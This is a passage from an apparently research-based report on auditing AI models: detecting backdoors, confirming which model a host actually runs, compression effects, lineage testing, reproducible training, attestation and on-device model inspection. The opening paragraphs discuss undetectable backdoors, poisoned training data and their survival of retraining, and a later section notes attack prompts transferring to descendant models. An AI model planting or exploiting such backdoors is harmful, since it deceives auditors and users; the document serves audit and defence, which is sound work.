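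Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 impossibility result that covers some language models, but it uses a cryptographic technique that is far too slow in practice, and even models with nothing planted in them must contain deliberately scrambled circuits. Khilar reports that Choudhary and colleagues have extended the proofs to trained image classifiers, showing that a backdoor can be undetectable to auditors who have the weights and realistic computing power. These impossibility proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Kaneko, whom Khilar also cites, argues that if an attacker can install a trigger just by training on poisoned data, an auditor with the weights can reconstruct it. The "Quartz ledger" experiments are consistent with this argument, but they are too few and too small to settle it.

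Goldwasser and colleagues also consider remedies that don't depend on detecting the backdoor. A customer could add random noise to every input to mask the small alterations that activate it, but this works only if the customer knows roughly how large the alterations are. Further training might disrupt a backdoor, but the black-box backdoors in their paper can survive it. The firm could instead prove that it ran an agreed training procedure correctly, including how it chose its random numbers. The proof would take considerably more work than the training itself, and the customer would need to know which procedure to ask for. With a fully open model, an auditor could also search the training data for poisoned examples.

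## Tracing a running model back to its released file and its training data

A backdoor audit examines one model file, so anyone relying on it has to know whether their system runs the same file. Explaining why the model behaves as it does requires tracing it back to its base model and training data. The evidence is strongest for the file itself and weakest for the training data, which only the developer can supply.

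### Matching the file

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash, and in practice changing a single weight gives a completely different one. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, so two people who compute the same one can be practically certain they have the same file. A university could print the hash in its audit report, and a hospital could compare it with the hash of its own copy without sending anyone several gigabytes of weights.

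A matching hash shows only that two files are the same. An attacker who replaces both the model and the hash on a download page will fool anyone who compares just those two, so the reference hash should come from somewhere else. Different hashes don't prove that the weights differ, because converting a model to another file format changes the hash and can leave every weight unchanged.

Comparing hashes works on a user's own machine because the user also controls the program that loads the file. A hosting company could publish the correct hash and run a different model, and most companies don't publish a hash at all. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that the "Model 4.5" people use today and the one they use tomorrow might be different models. A closed on-device model has a file that someone could in principle hash, but its maker may replace that file without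 notice the following week.

### Finding out what a host is running

Hosts have a motive to switch models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a host that bills for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters but runs the 70-billion-parameter one instead. At 16 bits per weight, the switch cuts the memory needed for the weights from 810 GB to 140 GB. A host might also compress the larger model, or divert requests to another version when demand is high.

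Since the customer sees only text, the customer has to identify the model from what it writes. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, did this with questions such as "Name a smell" and "Name a poet", each answered in one word. Most models give similar answers, but each has habits of its own. A model that says "petrichor" where the others say "lavender" will tend to say it again. Parikh recorded the answers of 94 models and scored each candidate by

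score = sum over the questions of log(share of the candidate's earlier answers that match the new one)

with a small allowance for answers that a candidate had never given. The highest score wins. Forty answers identified the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing.

In October 2026 Parikh used the method on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to competing hosts. The audit covered 96 combinations of host and open-weight model and cost $7.20. In 92 cases the answers matched the advertised model best. One of the other four was probably the right model with its reasoning switched off, and two remain unexplained.

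In the last case, a host that advertised Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was clearly running Google's Gemma 4 instead. Its answers matched 90 other models better than they matched Maverick, and it called itself Gemma 4 in two of three replies. The billing records were stronger evidence. Models divide text into tokens in different ways, and for three test messages the host billed 20, 43 and 24 tokens. Those are exactly Gemma 4's counts, while Maverick's are 15, 40 and 21. On the day of the audit, four in ten ordinary requests for Maverick went to this host. When Parikh reported the finding, the host replied that it was serving Meta's official release and did not address the token counts. Within a week, OpenRouter no longer listed the host.

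One confirmed substitution in 96 is reassuring about that marketplace, but less so about whether its hosts run the exact weights. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) separates claims about exact weights from claims about a named version or a whole family. Parikh's matches support a claim about the named version. A host could run a compressed copy and still match. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites earlier work in which fingerprinting failed to detect compressed substitutes.

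*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that resell unofficial access to closed models such as GPT-5 without documenting where their answers come from. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. The team tested 24 model offerings from three of the services, and 11 failed an identity check. On a test of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint is evidence of which model is running, not proof, and they do not extend their findings to the other 14 services.

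#### Swapping only some of the answers

A more careful cheat would send most requests to the real model and a few to a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this that depends on the advertised model having published weights. The auditor runs a local copy of the model and uses it to calculate how surprising each of the host's answers is:

score = (surprise of the answer − surprise the model would expect) ÷ standard deviation

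An honest host may use a different temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. That tends to shift all the scores together, so the auditor first adjusts for it. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest host would produce.

The test wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest hosts at most 6.9% of the time. When a cheaper model answered about 20 of 200 requests, the test caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It never caught the swap in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, running on the developer's own platform. A host that quietly keeps an older version might therefore escape detection, although the same substitution from another host was easier to catch. Scoring 200 answers took two to eight minutes on one data-centre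 processor, and the requests cost less than 16 cents.

If a model's weights are published, anyone who doubts a host can run the model themselves and compare its answers with the host's. This helps even customers who never run the model themselves. An auditor of a closed model has to use the developer's official service as the reference and hope that it is stable.

### What the hash of the weights leaves out

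Two systems can run identical weights and still behave differently. They may use different templates, which add the markers between turns in a chat. *As a Language Model* (2026) kept the weights fixed and switched the template on and off, which changed how the models spoke about themselves. A system prompt, the instructions a model reads before the conversation, can change much more.

Hosts often add such text without telling the customer. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared token counts at 75 endpoints (individual hosts' versions of a model) on the OpenRouter marketplace and found that 44% departed from the model's official template. Parikh sent a question about the date to several models through OpenRouter. OpenAI's GPT-4o used 12 input tokens, while xAI's Grok 4.7 used 1,247. Differences in how the two models count tokens are too small to explain a hundredfold gap, so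 someone had added a long text before the question. Because the requests went through OpenRouter, Parikh could not tell whether xAI or OpenRouter had added it.

A hidden system prompt can also make an honest host appear to be running a different model. Wang and colleagues ran five small open-weight models, with their weights unchanged, under three system prompts: a single blank space, one short sentence and a customer-service script of about 50 tokens. Of the 15 cases, one established identity test wrongly reported a different model in 10, and another did so in 8. Gao and colleagues had earlier used one of these tests to flag 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints, some of which may have been running the right weights behind an unfamiliar prompt.

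Wang and colleagues test a model by the tools it chooses instead of the text it writes. They give it several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and record which it picks. The test raised 1 false alarm in the same 15 cases and told apart all 630 pairs of different models they tried. But in experiments with OpenAI models, a host passed the test when it sent half its requests to the genuine model.

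A model's output also depends on the software that runs it. Parikh cites a 2025 experiment in which a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters received the same prompt 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness turned off, and produced 80 different answers. The answers differed because the number of requests the server processed together varied, which changed the order of its arithmetic and therefore the rounding.

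These details can make a good model perform badly. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes complaints about poor test scores from Moonshot AI's open-weight models, many of which resulted from wrong settings for how the model chooses words. Further tests showed widespread differences between Moonshot's own service and other hosts, so the company published a set of tests that any host can run. The full set takes about 15 hours on 16 data-centre processors, so few customers will run it themselves.

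On a local machine, the auditor can see every one of these parts and write them down.

| Part of the system | What it can change | What a local auditor can record |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Everything the model computes | Hash of the file |
| Adapter | The model's behaviour, through extra weights | Hash of the adapter |
| Template | Where the model takes each turn to start and end | Copy of the template |
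| System prompt | Tone, role and rules | Full text |
| Word-choice settings | How much answers vary, and their quality | The values |
| Filters and retrieved documents | What the model reads and what reaches the user | Versions and copies |
| Software and hardware | Rounding, and sometimes whole answers | Version numbers and processor type |

An audit report that gives only the first row identifies the model but not the system that people used.

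### From the released file to a compressed one

Most people who run a model at home do not run the file that its developer tested. The software developer Simon Willison observes that most AI labs leave quantisation and format conversion to volunteers and hosting companies. For example, VESSL AI made *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* by compressing Moonshot AI's model, and evaluated the result itself. The release page credits Moonshot AI with the underlying model and its abilities.

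Compression works by rounding. Take four weights:

0.70, −0.33, 0.12, 0.04

A simple 4-bit method stores each weight as a whole number from −7 to 7 and multiplies it by a shared step size. The largest weight sets the step at 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10. The stored numbers are 7, −3, 1 and 0, and the model will compute with

0.70, −0.30, 0.10, 0

No weight has changed by more than 0.04, but the smallest is now zero. If these weights multiply the inputs 1, 2, 1 and 3, the original total is 0.28 and the compressed total is 0.20. If a later part of this imaginary model refused a request whenever the total exceeded 0.25, the original would refuse and the compressed copy would comply.

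One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for all the weights that share its step. If the first weight were 2.80, the step would be 0.40, and both 0.12 and 0.04 would become zero. Engineers limit this error by giving each small group of weights its own step, and VESSL AI's file uses groups of 128.

Real models have billions of weights, and most of the rounding errors roughly cancel out. Those that remain are easiest to see in long answers. If rounding changed one word in a thousand, a ten-word answer would come out unchanged 99% of the time, but a thousand-word answer only 37% of the time, and one changed word can change the rest of an argument. Kimi includes competition mathematics problems in its tests and allows the model up to 98,304 tokens on each. The company says that such long outputs expose quantisation damage that short tests hide.

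*OPEN-1B*, a project by the company Gensyn, measured the effect of low precision during training. Gensyn trained a small model mostly with 8-bit arithmetic and a second copy of the design with 16-bit arithmetic, using the same data in the same order. The 8-bit model's final prediction loss was about 0.2 higher, which means that it gave the correct next token a probability about 18% lower on average. Rounding throughout training is harsher in some ways than compressing a finished model, since the errors feed back into learning, but milder in others, since the model can adapt to them. The result is therefore evidence that precision matters, but not an estimate of how much worse a typical 8-bit download performs.

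An average can also hide which users lose accuracy. In *Tiny, Always-on and Fragile*, Hutiri, Ding and colleagues (2022) found that engineering choices, including how many weights developers removed to save space, could make small networks that detect spoken keywords less reliable for one sex than for the other. If compression lowered accuracy by ten percentage points for a tenth of a model's users and left it unchanged for everyone else, overall accuracy would fall by only one point, and a developer might well accept that.

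An auditor should test the compressed file that people will use, even if the original has already been audited. The tests should cover refusals and differences between groups as well as accuracy. The auditor can often confirm that the compressed file came from the original. Simple rounding is a fixed calculation, so anyone with the original file, the conversion program and its settings can repeat the conversion and compare hashes. For methods that use sample text to choose their steps, the auditor also needs that text.

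### Whether one model descends from another

An auditor can't repeat fine-tuning in the same way unless the developer publishes the examples. A company may also choose not to say whose model it started from. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, markets Palmyra X5 as its own model and has not named a base for it. In Parikh's tests, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B answered most like Palmyra. It gave Palmyra's answers about ten times the probability, per question, that the next candidate did. Palmyra was also the model most like Qwen3. As Parikh says, this shows that the two answer alike but does not prove that one came from the other. They might have been trained on similar data, or one might have been trained on the other's answers.

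A model's ancestry matters because models inherit faults from the models they descend from. According to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), attack prompts tuned to a base model work better on its descendants than prompts tuned to an unrelated model. When a researcher finds a vulnerability in a popular base model, its descendants are the first models to check. Several of the backdoor detectors in the previous section also need the right base model for comparison.

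If the auditor can only send prompts to the suspect model, it is hard to decide how much similarity to the alleged parent is evidence of a link. Unrelated models also give many of the same answers, such as that Paris is the capital of France. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore also compares the suspect with control models known to be unrelated to it. Suppose the suspect gives the same next word as the alleged parent on 700 of 1,000 prompts, and the same next word as the most similar control on 600. If the prompts are independent, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 800,000 tries. If the parent had matched on only 620, chance would produce the gap nearly one time in five, and the auditor should draw no conclusion.

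The auditor sets the rate of false accusations by choosing how unlikely a match must be by chance before it counts as evidence. This threshold must be stricter when there are more candidate parents. At the usual threshold of one in 20, a model that descends from none of 100 candidates would still match about five of them by chance. Dividing the threshold by the number of candidates, to one in 2,000, brings the chance of any false match back to about 5%. A stricter threshold doesn't correct for badly chosen control models. If the alleged parent and the suspect both work in Finnish and no control does, a test in Finnish will make the two look related even if they aren't.

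The risk of missing a descendant is harder to quantify, because it depends on how much the later training changed the model. In Wang and colleagues' data on tool choice, three Hermes models had been trained with the same recipe from different base models, yet each still chose tools more like its own base than like the other two. But a Qwen3 model with extra training in reasoning was about 14 times as far from its relatives as they were from one another, so a test based on tool choice could easily have classified it as unrelated.

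Weights give more direct evidence. Two models trained from different random starting values end up with almost unrelated weights, while fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. An auditor with both files can therefore measure the cosine similarity between their weights. Someone hiding a theft could shuffle the neurons, which reorders the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so better methods first look for a matching order.

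*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compares seven such methods on families of models whose ancestry the researchers controlled. Descendants in its first benchmark had gone through fine-tuning, random disturbance, the removal of 30% of their weights, or 8-bit compression. The benchmark also includes students, which learned to copy another model's outputs but never received its weights. It counts students as unrelated, which is sensible for a test of weights, but a court might disagree because a student can reproduce much of its teacher's work.

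Benchmarks like this are too small to support an accusation by themselves. The language-model part has only 24 unrelated pairs, drawn from small models of about 30 million parameters. By the formula for rare failures, a method that got all 24 right could still have a false-match rate of about 12%. AgentProv made no errors when checking that each of 36 models matched itself, but its error rate on that check could still be 8%. Parikh's method, which uses one-word answers, placed models in the right family 96% of the time with 40 questions, but only when the true model was among the 94 on file. A model that wasn't on file would have been assigned to its nearest relative.

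### What the weights cannot say about the data

An auditor who has traced a local model to its base model still can't answer four common questions about the base from its weights alone.

- **Copyright:** did the developer train on a particular book? If the model recites several pages of it, the answer is almost certainly yes. If the model can't, the book may still have been in the data.
- **Consent:** did the people who wrote the text agree to its use? A recited passage looks the same whether the developer licensed it or copied it from a pirate site.
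- **The source of a bias:** a model that rates women's loan applications lower may have picked that up from web pages, from the examples in its fine-tuning or from the people who graded its answers. An auditor can measure the bias in the weights, and even reduce it, without knowing which.
- **Test contamination:** did the test questions appear in the training text? A high score might show ability or memory.

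An auditor who has the training data can search it directly for the book or the test questions. This is the main advantage of a fully open model over one that is only open-weight. OPEN-1B lists OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia as examples of fully open models. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops OLMo 3, also offers OlmoTrace, a tool that searches the training text for passages that match parts of a model's answer word for word.

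A matching passage in the training data is a good lead when investigating a copyright claim or a strange factual error, but it does not show that the passage caused the answer, because the model might have produced the same words without it. A search for exact wording also misses sources that the model has paraphrased. The source of a bias is even harder to trace. An auditor can count how often the data describes nurses as women, but showing that those sentences caused the bias would require changing them and retraining the model.

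Having the data also doesn't show whether the developer had the right to use it. Gensyn describes its four sources as permissively licensed, and it kept only code files with permissive licences. But about 80% of the training text came from web pages, and a licence on the collection doesn't mean the people who wrote the pages agreed to their use.

### Repeating the training

An auditor who searches the published data has to trust that the developer trained on exactly that data. A dishonest developer could leave out a few hundred poisoned examples. Retraining an ordinary fully open model would not expose the omission, because the weights would differ slightly even if the published data were complete.

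The reason is rounding again. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Processors split long sums in different ways, so two machines can follow the same steps and get increasingly different results over millions of additions.

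OPEN-1B removes these differences. Its software adds numbers in a fixed order and rounds them the same way on every type of processor, and it derives every random choice from a single starting number. The data also arrives in the same order however many machines take part. Gensyn computed a hash of the model's state at each of the 80,957 training steps. Anyone can replay a step on a supported graphics card or a Mac and check that the result matches bit for bit. Failures forced Gensyn to restart the run several times, and it checked the hashes of the repeated steps against those from the earlier attempt.

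The fixed order lets an auditor determine with unusual precision whether the model was trained on a given document. The run used 400 billion of the collection's roughly 450 billion tokens, so it never reached about a tenth of the text. The auditor can work out whether the document was in that tenth and, if not, at which step the model was trained on it.

Small size plainly helps here. A standard estimate of the computation needed for training is

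operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and four more when training corrects it. OPEN-1B has 1.61 billion parameters, which gives

6 × 1.61 billion × 400 billion ≈ 3.9 × 10²¹

The original run used 48 data-centre processors for 27.8 days. One such processor would need about 3.7 years. At an assumed $2.50 per processor-hour, repeating the whole run would cost roughly $80,000, which a regulator or a large university could afford. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 1,600 times as much computation, which would cost about $130 million at the same efficiency.

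Gensyn plans for many volunteers to check separate steps. A typical step would take one of those processors about 22 minutes, and a home computer far longer. Gensyn released full copies of the model only every 100 steps, so a volunteer who picks a step in between may first have to replay the steps since the last copy.

The number of steps that need checking depends on how many the developer secretly altered. If it altered 1% of them, checking 299 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered step. If it altered only one, the same chance would require checking about 77,000 of the 80,957 steps. OPEN-1B cites research showing that a few poisoned examples can be enough for a backdoor, so the second case is the greater concern and the reason to want volunteers to cover the whole run.

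Training with this method was about five times slower than with ordinary software, and hashing at every step slowed it further. OPEN-1B, which Gensyn trained on a tenth as much text as the Allen Institute used for OLMo 2 1B, scored 50.1 on a set of ten standard tests, compared with 61.5 for the older model. Gensyn also calls its arithmetic library proprietary, so a volunteer who uses it relies on the company's own software to check its training, although the results from different processors must still match.

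The proof covers only the base model. Someone who turns OPEN-1B into a chat assistant would have to document that step too. A perfect replay shows which data went in but not whether it was good, because the hashes will match even if the published text contains a poisoned page.

### Hosted systems that prove what they run

A hosted service could give customers some of the assurance of a local file, without their needing the hardware to run it, by proving to each customer which software it is running. The usual method is attestation, in which a protected part of the server's processor computes a hash of the software and signs it. If a host of open-weight models attested to the weights as well as the software, a customer could compare the hash of the weights with that of the published file. That would have settled the dispute over Llama 4 Maverick without anyone having to question the model.

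Tang proposes something similar for closed models. Each version would carry a hash in its name. The developer would run its safety tests inside protected hardware that records the full transcripts. It would also deposit a copy of the model for release on an agreed schedule, perhaps once public models had overtaken it. After the release, outsiders could confirm that the tested model was the one people had used. Until then, they would have to rely on the hardware's signature or on mathematical proofs that a particular model produced particular answers.

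Apple already runs a large service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests that exceed what the model on an iPhone or Mac can do. It offers ways to check the software that an ordinary hosted model does not. Apple publishes the programs its servers run and provides an environment in which researchers can run those programs themselves. A device checks the server's attestation before sending a request, and users can view a log of the software that handled their requests.

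*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) examines how far outsiders can check the system. Apple has released only part of the source code, the human-readable instructions from which it makes the programs. Outsiders also cannot reproduce the builds, which would mean turning the source code into a program and getting exactly the same file as Apple, with the same hash. Researchers can therefore confirm that a server runs the program Apple published, but not that the program matches the published source code. They can instead take the finished program apart, but this is slow.

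Dittmar and colleagues found three ways in which Apple's server behaved differently from what its source code and documentation describe. The source code contains a check on the digital signature of a token that shows a device may use the service, but the server still answered when the researchers overwrote the signature with zeros. The documentation says that the server also verifies that two kinds of token belong together, but tokens from two different Macs worked in combination. Tokens meant for one use worked between two and five times.

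These faults concern who may use the service, and the team did not find that Apple was storing users' requests. Devices broadly followed the published protocol, and answers did not depend on earlier questions. But the researchers also had trouble with the first step in tracing an answer, which is finding out where it came from. The device chooses between its own model and the cloud without telling the user. Proofreading a text stayed on the device, while summarising one went to Apple's servers.

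The model was harder to examine than the software around it. Apple offers no general way to send it questions, so the team switched off two security features on a Mac, built a chat program and collected access tokens from several devices to get around a limit of roughly 1,000 requests per token. To find out whether Apple had changed the model between December 2025 and March 2026, they had to repeat some earlier questions and compare the answers, much as Parikh's customers would. The team reported the faults to Apple before publication. Apple thanked them and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

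## Inspecting closed models inside phones, browsers and apps

Many models, including Apple's on-device model, are stored on people's own machines even though their makers never published them for study. Many developers don't disclose that their apps contain a model. Outsiders have still found such models, run test inputs through them and sometimes copied them in full. They have uncovered faults this way, but they can rarely trace a model's output through the rest of the app or to the company's servers.

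### Finding a model and feeding it inputs

An auditor first has to discover that the model exists. The quick way is to unpack the app and search for the file types and function names that common machine-learning software uses. This fails when a developer has scrambled the names or written their own software. West, Thiemt and colleagues (2024), in *A Picture is Worth 500 Labels*, ran into both obstacles when they studied Instagram and TikTok on Android phones. An app can call tens of thousands of functions a second, and monitoring each one would have overloaded the phone. The team instead modified the part of Android that handles such calls to record their inputs and outputs. They then searched the records for signs of a model, such as lists of numbers between 0 and 1 that might be probabilities. In TikTok they found messages containing a count of faces, an age and a value called "boy prob".

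The auditor next traces the path from the model's input to its result, because the result might depend on more than the auditor thinks. For example, an app could estimate a user's age from both a photo and the videos the user watches, so an auditor who varied only the photo would misjudge the app.

The auditor can then feed the model chosen inputs. Instagram runs its model when the user selects a picture, so West and colleagues made the app process thousands of stored images. TikTok runs its model continuously on the camera feed, so they placed a phone in a dark room, facing a screen, and showed it photographs for two weeks. In both cases they could read the model's numerical scores, which the apps don't display, but not its weights. In Casper and colleagues' terms, this is grey-box access.

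Copying the model off the device gives white-box access. Encryption makes copying harder but can't rule it out on an ordinary phone, because the phone has to decrypt the weights to use them, and someone with full control of the phone can often read its memory then. West and colleagues chose not to copy the weights because they believed this would infringe the companies' intellectual property.

### How exposed the models are

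In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found on-device models in 1,468 of them, or about 3%. Of these apps, 41% did not protect their models at all, so anyone who unpacked the app could take the file. Fairly simple methods still extracted models from 66% of the protected apps the team tried. Most of the models were commercial products for jobs such as recognising faces and reading bank cards.

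Ren and colleagues built DeMistify (2024), a tool that locates a model inside an app and reuses it without the developer's help. It worked on 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, or 83%. That is the share of apps whose models an outsider could run, protected or not, while the earlier 41% is the share with no protection, so the two figures don't show that exposure doubled after 2020.

Both counts probably leave out the best-hidden models. West and colleagues examined several earlier detection methods, including the one from 2020, and concluded that none could have found TikTok's vision models, which run in a closed format in a part of the app that those methods don't trace. The 41% therefore applies only to apps whose models a fairly simple search can find, and the share among all apps may be lower. A company can also make an audit less likely by hiding its model well, whatever the model does.

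### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to its iCloud storage. A neural network, NeuralHash, would reduce each photo to a 96-bit fingerprint, which the phone would compare with the fingerprints of known abuse images. NeuralHash is a perceptual hash, which should give the same fingerprint to a photo and to a slightly cropped or recompressed copy. An ordinary file hash would miss such copies, because changing even one pixel changes the hash.

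Apple had not yet switched the system on, but a developer using the apparent pseudonym Asuhariet Ygvar found the network already in Apple's operating systems and published a tool for converting it to a standard format. Within hours, another researcher, Cory Cornelius, had made two unrelated pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that this was not the final version of NeuralHash.

People feared that someone could frame an innocent person by sending them a harmless-looking picture with the fingerprint of an illegal one. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* (2021) argued that the discovery changed little. Forged matches were to be expected, because anyone with the network can gradually adjust a picture until its fingerprint matches the one they want. To frame someone, though, the attacker would also have to know a fingerprint on Apple's secret list, get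 past a second perceptual hash on Apple's servers, and fool a human reviewer. Nobody outside Apple could test the second hash or the reviewers. The post suggested that Apple at least publish figures on how often both hashes were wrong about the same picture.

Five years later, *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, USENIX Security 2026) measured how often ordinary photos match by accident. The researchers took the network from an iPhone and ran it on 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces. If every 96-bit fingerprint were equally likely, the first match between two different photos would be expected after about 2⁴⁸, or 280 trillion, photos. It came after about 70,000. In the whole set, 24 photos shared a fingerprint with a visibly different one, and the number rose to 588 when the researchers blurred the photos heavily. A set of the same size without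 people in it produced no false matches.

Faces seem to use only a small part of the fingerprint's range. In a good hash each bit is 1 about half the time and tells you nothing about the other bits. For faces, 30 of the 96 bits were 1 less than 35% or more than 65% of the time, and many bits tended to agree or disagree with one another. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculated that on unblurred faces NeuralHash produces about as many false matches as a perfect hash of 30.7 bits would:

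chance that two different faces match = 1 ÷ 2³⁰·⁷, or about 1 in 1.7 billion

The photos in the set form about 20 billion pairs, so even a rate this small should produce roughly a dozen false matches.

It is harder to say whether such errors would have led to false accusations. Suppose that Apple's list held 200,000 images and that they produced false matches at the same rate as the celebrity portraits. About one in 8,700 new portraits would then match something on the list, and a user with 10,000 portraits would have about one false match on average. Apple's engineers have said that the system would act only after about 30 matches. If false matches were independent, the chance of this user reaching 30 would be far below the one in a trillion per year that Apple claimed for wrongly flagging an account. But family albums are full of similar pictures of the same few people, so one false match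 may well make others more likely. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel accept that the threshold and further checks could greatly reduce false reports. Their figures show that the fingerprint is weak, but do not test Apple's claim about the whole system.

NeuralHash also missed many pictures it should have matched. Of at least 4,629 duplicates and near-duplicates in the set, 64.7% did not get the same fingerprint. The researchers counted only exact matches, and they note that Apple's documents also describe accepting near matches, which would catch more copies but also cause more false alarms. The error rates may differ in practice because the researchers could not use real abuse images and more than 70% of the photos show white people.

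When they reported all this to Apple, the company reproduced every result and said it was looking for solutions. Apple had long since withdrawn the scanning plan, but the paper states that NeuralHash is still on all Apple's devices, for a purpose Apple has not disclosed, and that a new version appeared on Macs in early 2024 without explanation. The new version produced false matches at a similar rate. With a copy of the network, outsiders could measure its errors precisely but could not learn what Apple now uses it for.

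### What TikTok and Instagram infer from a face

TikTok's vision model estimates the age and sex of anyone who appears in front of the app's camera, even if the user hasn't chosen a filter. West and colleagues tested it with 44,903 photos from FairFace, a public collection labelled by age range, sex and ethnicity. For children aged 0 to 2, the median estimate was 13, also the minimum age for a TikTok account. The median was too high in the other young age groups as well, and became accurate only at around 40. The model's confidence in its estimates of sex was lowest for Black people. Its age estimates for young people were most accurate for Asian faces, but the differences between ethnic groups shrank with age.

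An age check that relied on these estimates would let many young children through, but it isn't clear that any check does. TikTok's chief executive told the US Congress in 2023 that the company would try to match the age a user gives with the videos the user posts, but the researchers found nothing linking that promise to this model. They followed the estimates as far as an encrypted file on the phone but did not find out what the app did with them. Without the training data, they couldn't say why the model overestimates toddlers' ages by ten years. The training data may have included few toddlers, or the developers may have built the model for another purpose and never tested it on them. Photographing a screen instead of a live face might also have added some error.

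Instagram's model runs when a user selects a picture for a Reel (a short video), before the user posts anything. It scores the picture for 512 concepts, such as beards, crucifixes and the Eiffel Tower, and passes on the ten with the highest scores. To compare groups, the researchers generated portraits of people with and without particular features and checked most of the portraits by hand. The table gives the AUROC as a percentage, so 50 is no better than guessing.

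| Feature | Group with the lowest score | Group with the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | Asian women, 78.0 | White men, 94.2 |
| Sunglasses | Indian women, 81.9 | White men, 96.4 |
| Long hair | White women, 64.9 | Black women, 83.0 |
| Jewellery | White women, 55.6 | White men, 70.5 |
| Blond hair | White men, 72.5 | Black women, 98.3 |
| Braids | Indian women, 15.2 | White men, 84.3 |

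The gaps are large, but they don't all favor the same group. White men did best on glasses and worst on blond hair. The 15.2 for Indian women's braids means the model usually scored portraits without braids higher. That result is so odd that it may reflect those particular portraits more than the model. Generated faces might also contain oddities that real photos lack.

The researchers then replaced the background of each portrait with plain grey and looked for concepts unrelated to the images. "Great Wall of China" scored highest for Asian women, and "nudity" scored highest for white men. Users who never see these scores cannot object to them. How much harm the scores could do depends on how Instagram uses them, if at all. The study could not determine whether Instagram uses them to recommend videos, choose advertisements or moderate posts.

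The researchers' observations may be incomplete. Both apps seemed to run fewer functions when the team attached its analysis tool, as apps often do when they detect signs of tampering. TikTok also contained code for rating beauty and recognising facial expressions. This code never ran during the tests, but it could still run for some users.

In a follow-up article, *A Glimpse Into the Pandora's Box*, the team reports no evidence that TikTok's estimates left the phone. The check was worthwhile because an app that processes data locally can still send away what it extracts. The article cites an earlier study in which researchers found that Cisco's Webex conferencing software was measuring users' audio while they were muted. Cisco stopped after the researchers reported it, so an audit can change a product even without legal force.

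The team also told 21 users of the two apps what the models do. None of them had known about the models. The users objected more strongly to TikTok's model, which starts without any action they could connect with it, than to Instagram's, which starts only after they choose a picture. Several parents worried about what TikTok might infer about their children. Eight of the 21 later said they used the apps less, and one had uninstalled TikTok. The group is far too small to represent users in general.

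### The file that Chrome installed

The dispute in the Chrome case was about how the model got onto people's computers, and nobody tested its answers. Alexander Hanff, a computer scientist, published his evidence in May 2026 in That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*. On 23 April he had created a new Chrome profile on a Mac for an automated survey of 100 websites, and nobody typed or clicked in it. According to the Mac's log of file changes, which Chrome can't edit, Chrome created a folder for its AI model on 24 April, and the finished file was in place 14 minutes and 28 seconds later. The file held the weights of Gemini Nano. Chrome's records gave the same version number and showed that the browser had assessed the computer's graphics memory. Hanff also cited reports from Windows users that Chrome downloaded the file again whenever they deleted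 it.

A reporter repeated part of this for Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*. The reporter found the file where Hanff had said it would be and deleted it, but it came back several minutes later. The file was missing from a second Mac and from a colleague's laptop, and it appeared on one computer only after a Chrome update. Someone who checked just one of these machines could have concluded either that Chrome downloads the file or that it doesn't.

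Google replied that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024. It said the model supports scam detection and tools for web developers without sending users' data to the cloud, and uninstalls itself when a device runs short of resources. Google also said it had begun giving users a switch in Chrome's settings in February that removes the model and stops further downloads. Engadget pointed out that Hanff seemed to have missed this switch. Google did not claim in its statement that Chrome asks users before the first download.

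The cause of the download is less certain than the download itself. Google's documentation from 2025 says that Chrome fetches the model when a website first calls one of the browser's AI functions. In a new profile with scam detection on, a site can also trigger the download just by checking whether the model is available. Hanff's profile was new and visited websites automatically, so one of them might have triggered the download. He attributes it to a Chrome setting whose name refers to background downloads. Later evidence gives his explanation some support. Windows Report's *Google Is Testing a 'High-Engagement Signal' Trigger for Chrome's 4GB AI Model* describes new code suggesting that Chrome may wait for a sign of heavy use instead of downloading the model unconditionally. According to Kerns, Google also updated its help page in August to say that the download needs about 20 GB of free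 disk space.

In Hanff's professional opinion, the installation breaks European privacy law, which requires a company to get consent before storing information on someone's device unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user requested. The outcome would depend largely on whether a regulator accepted scam detection as part of the service people request when they install a browser.

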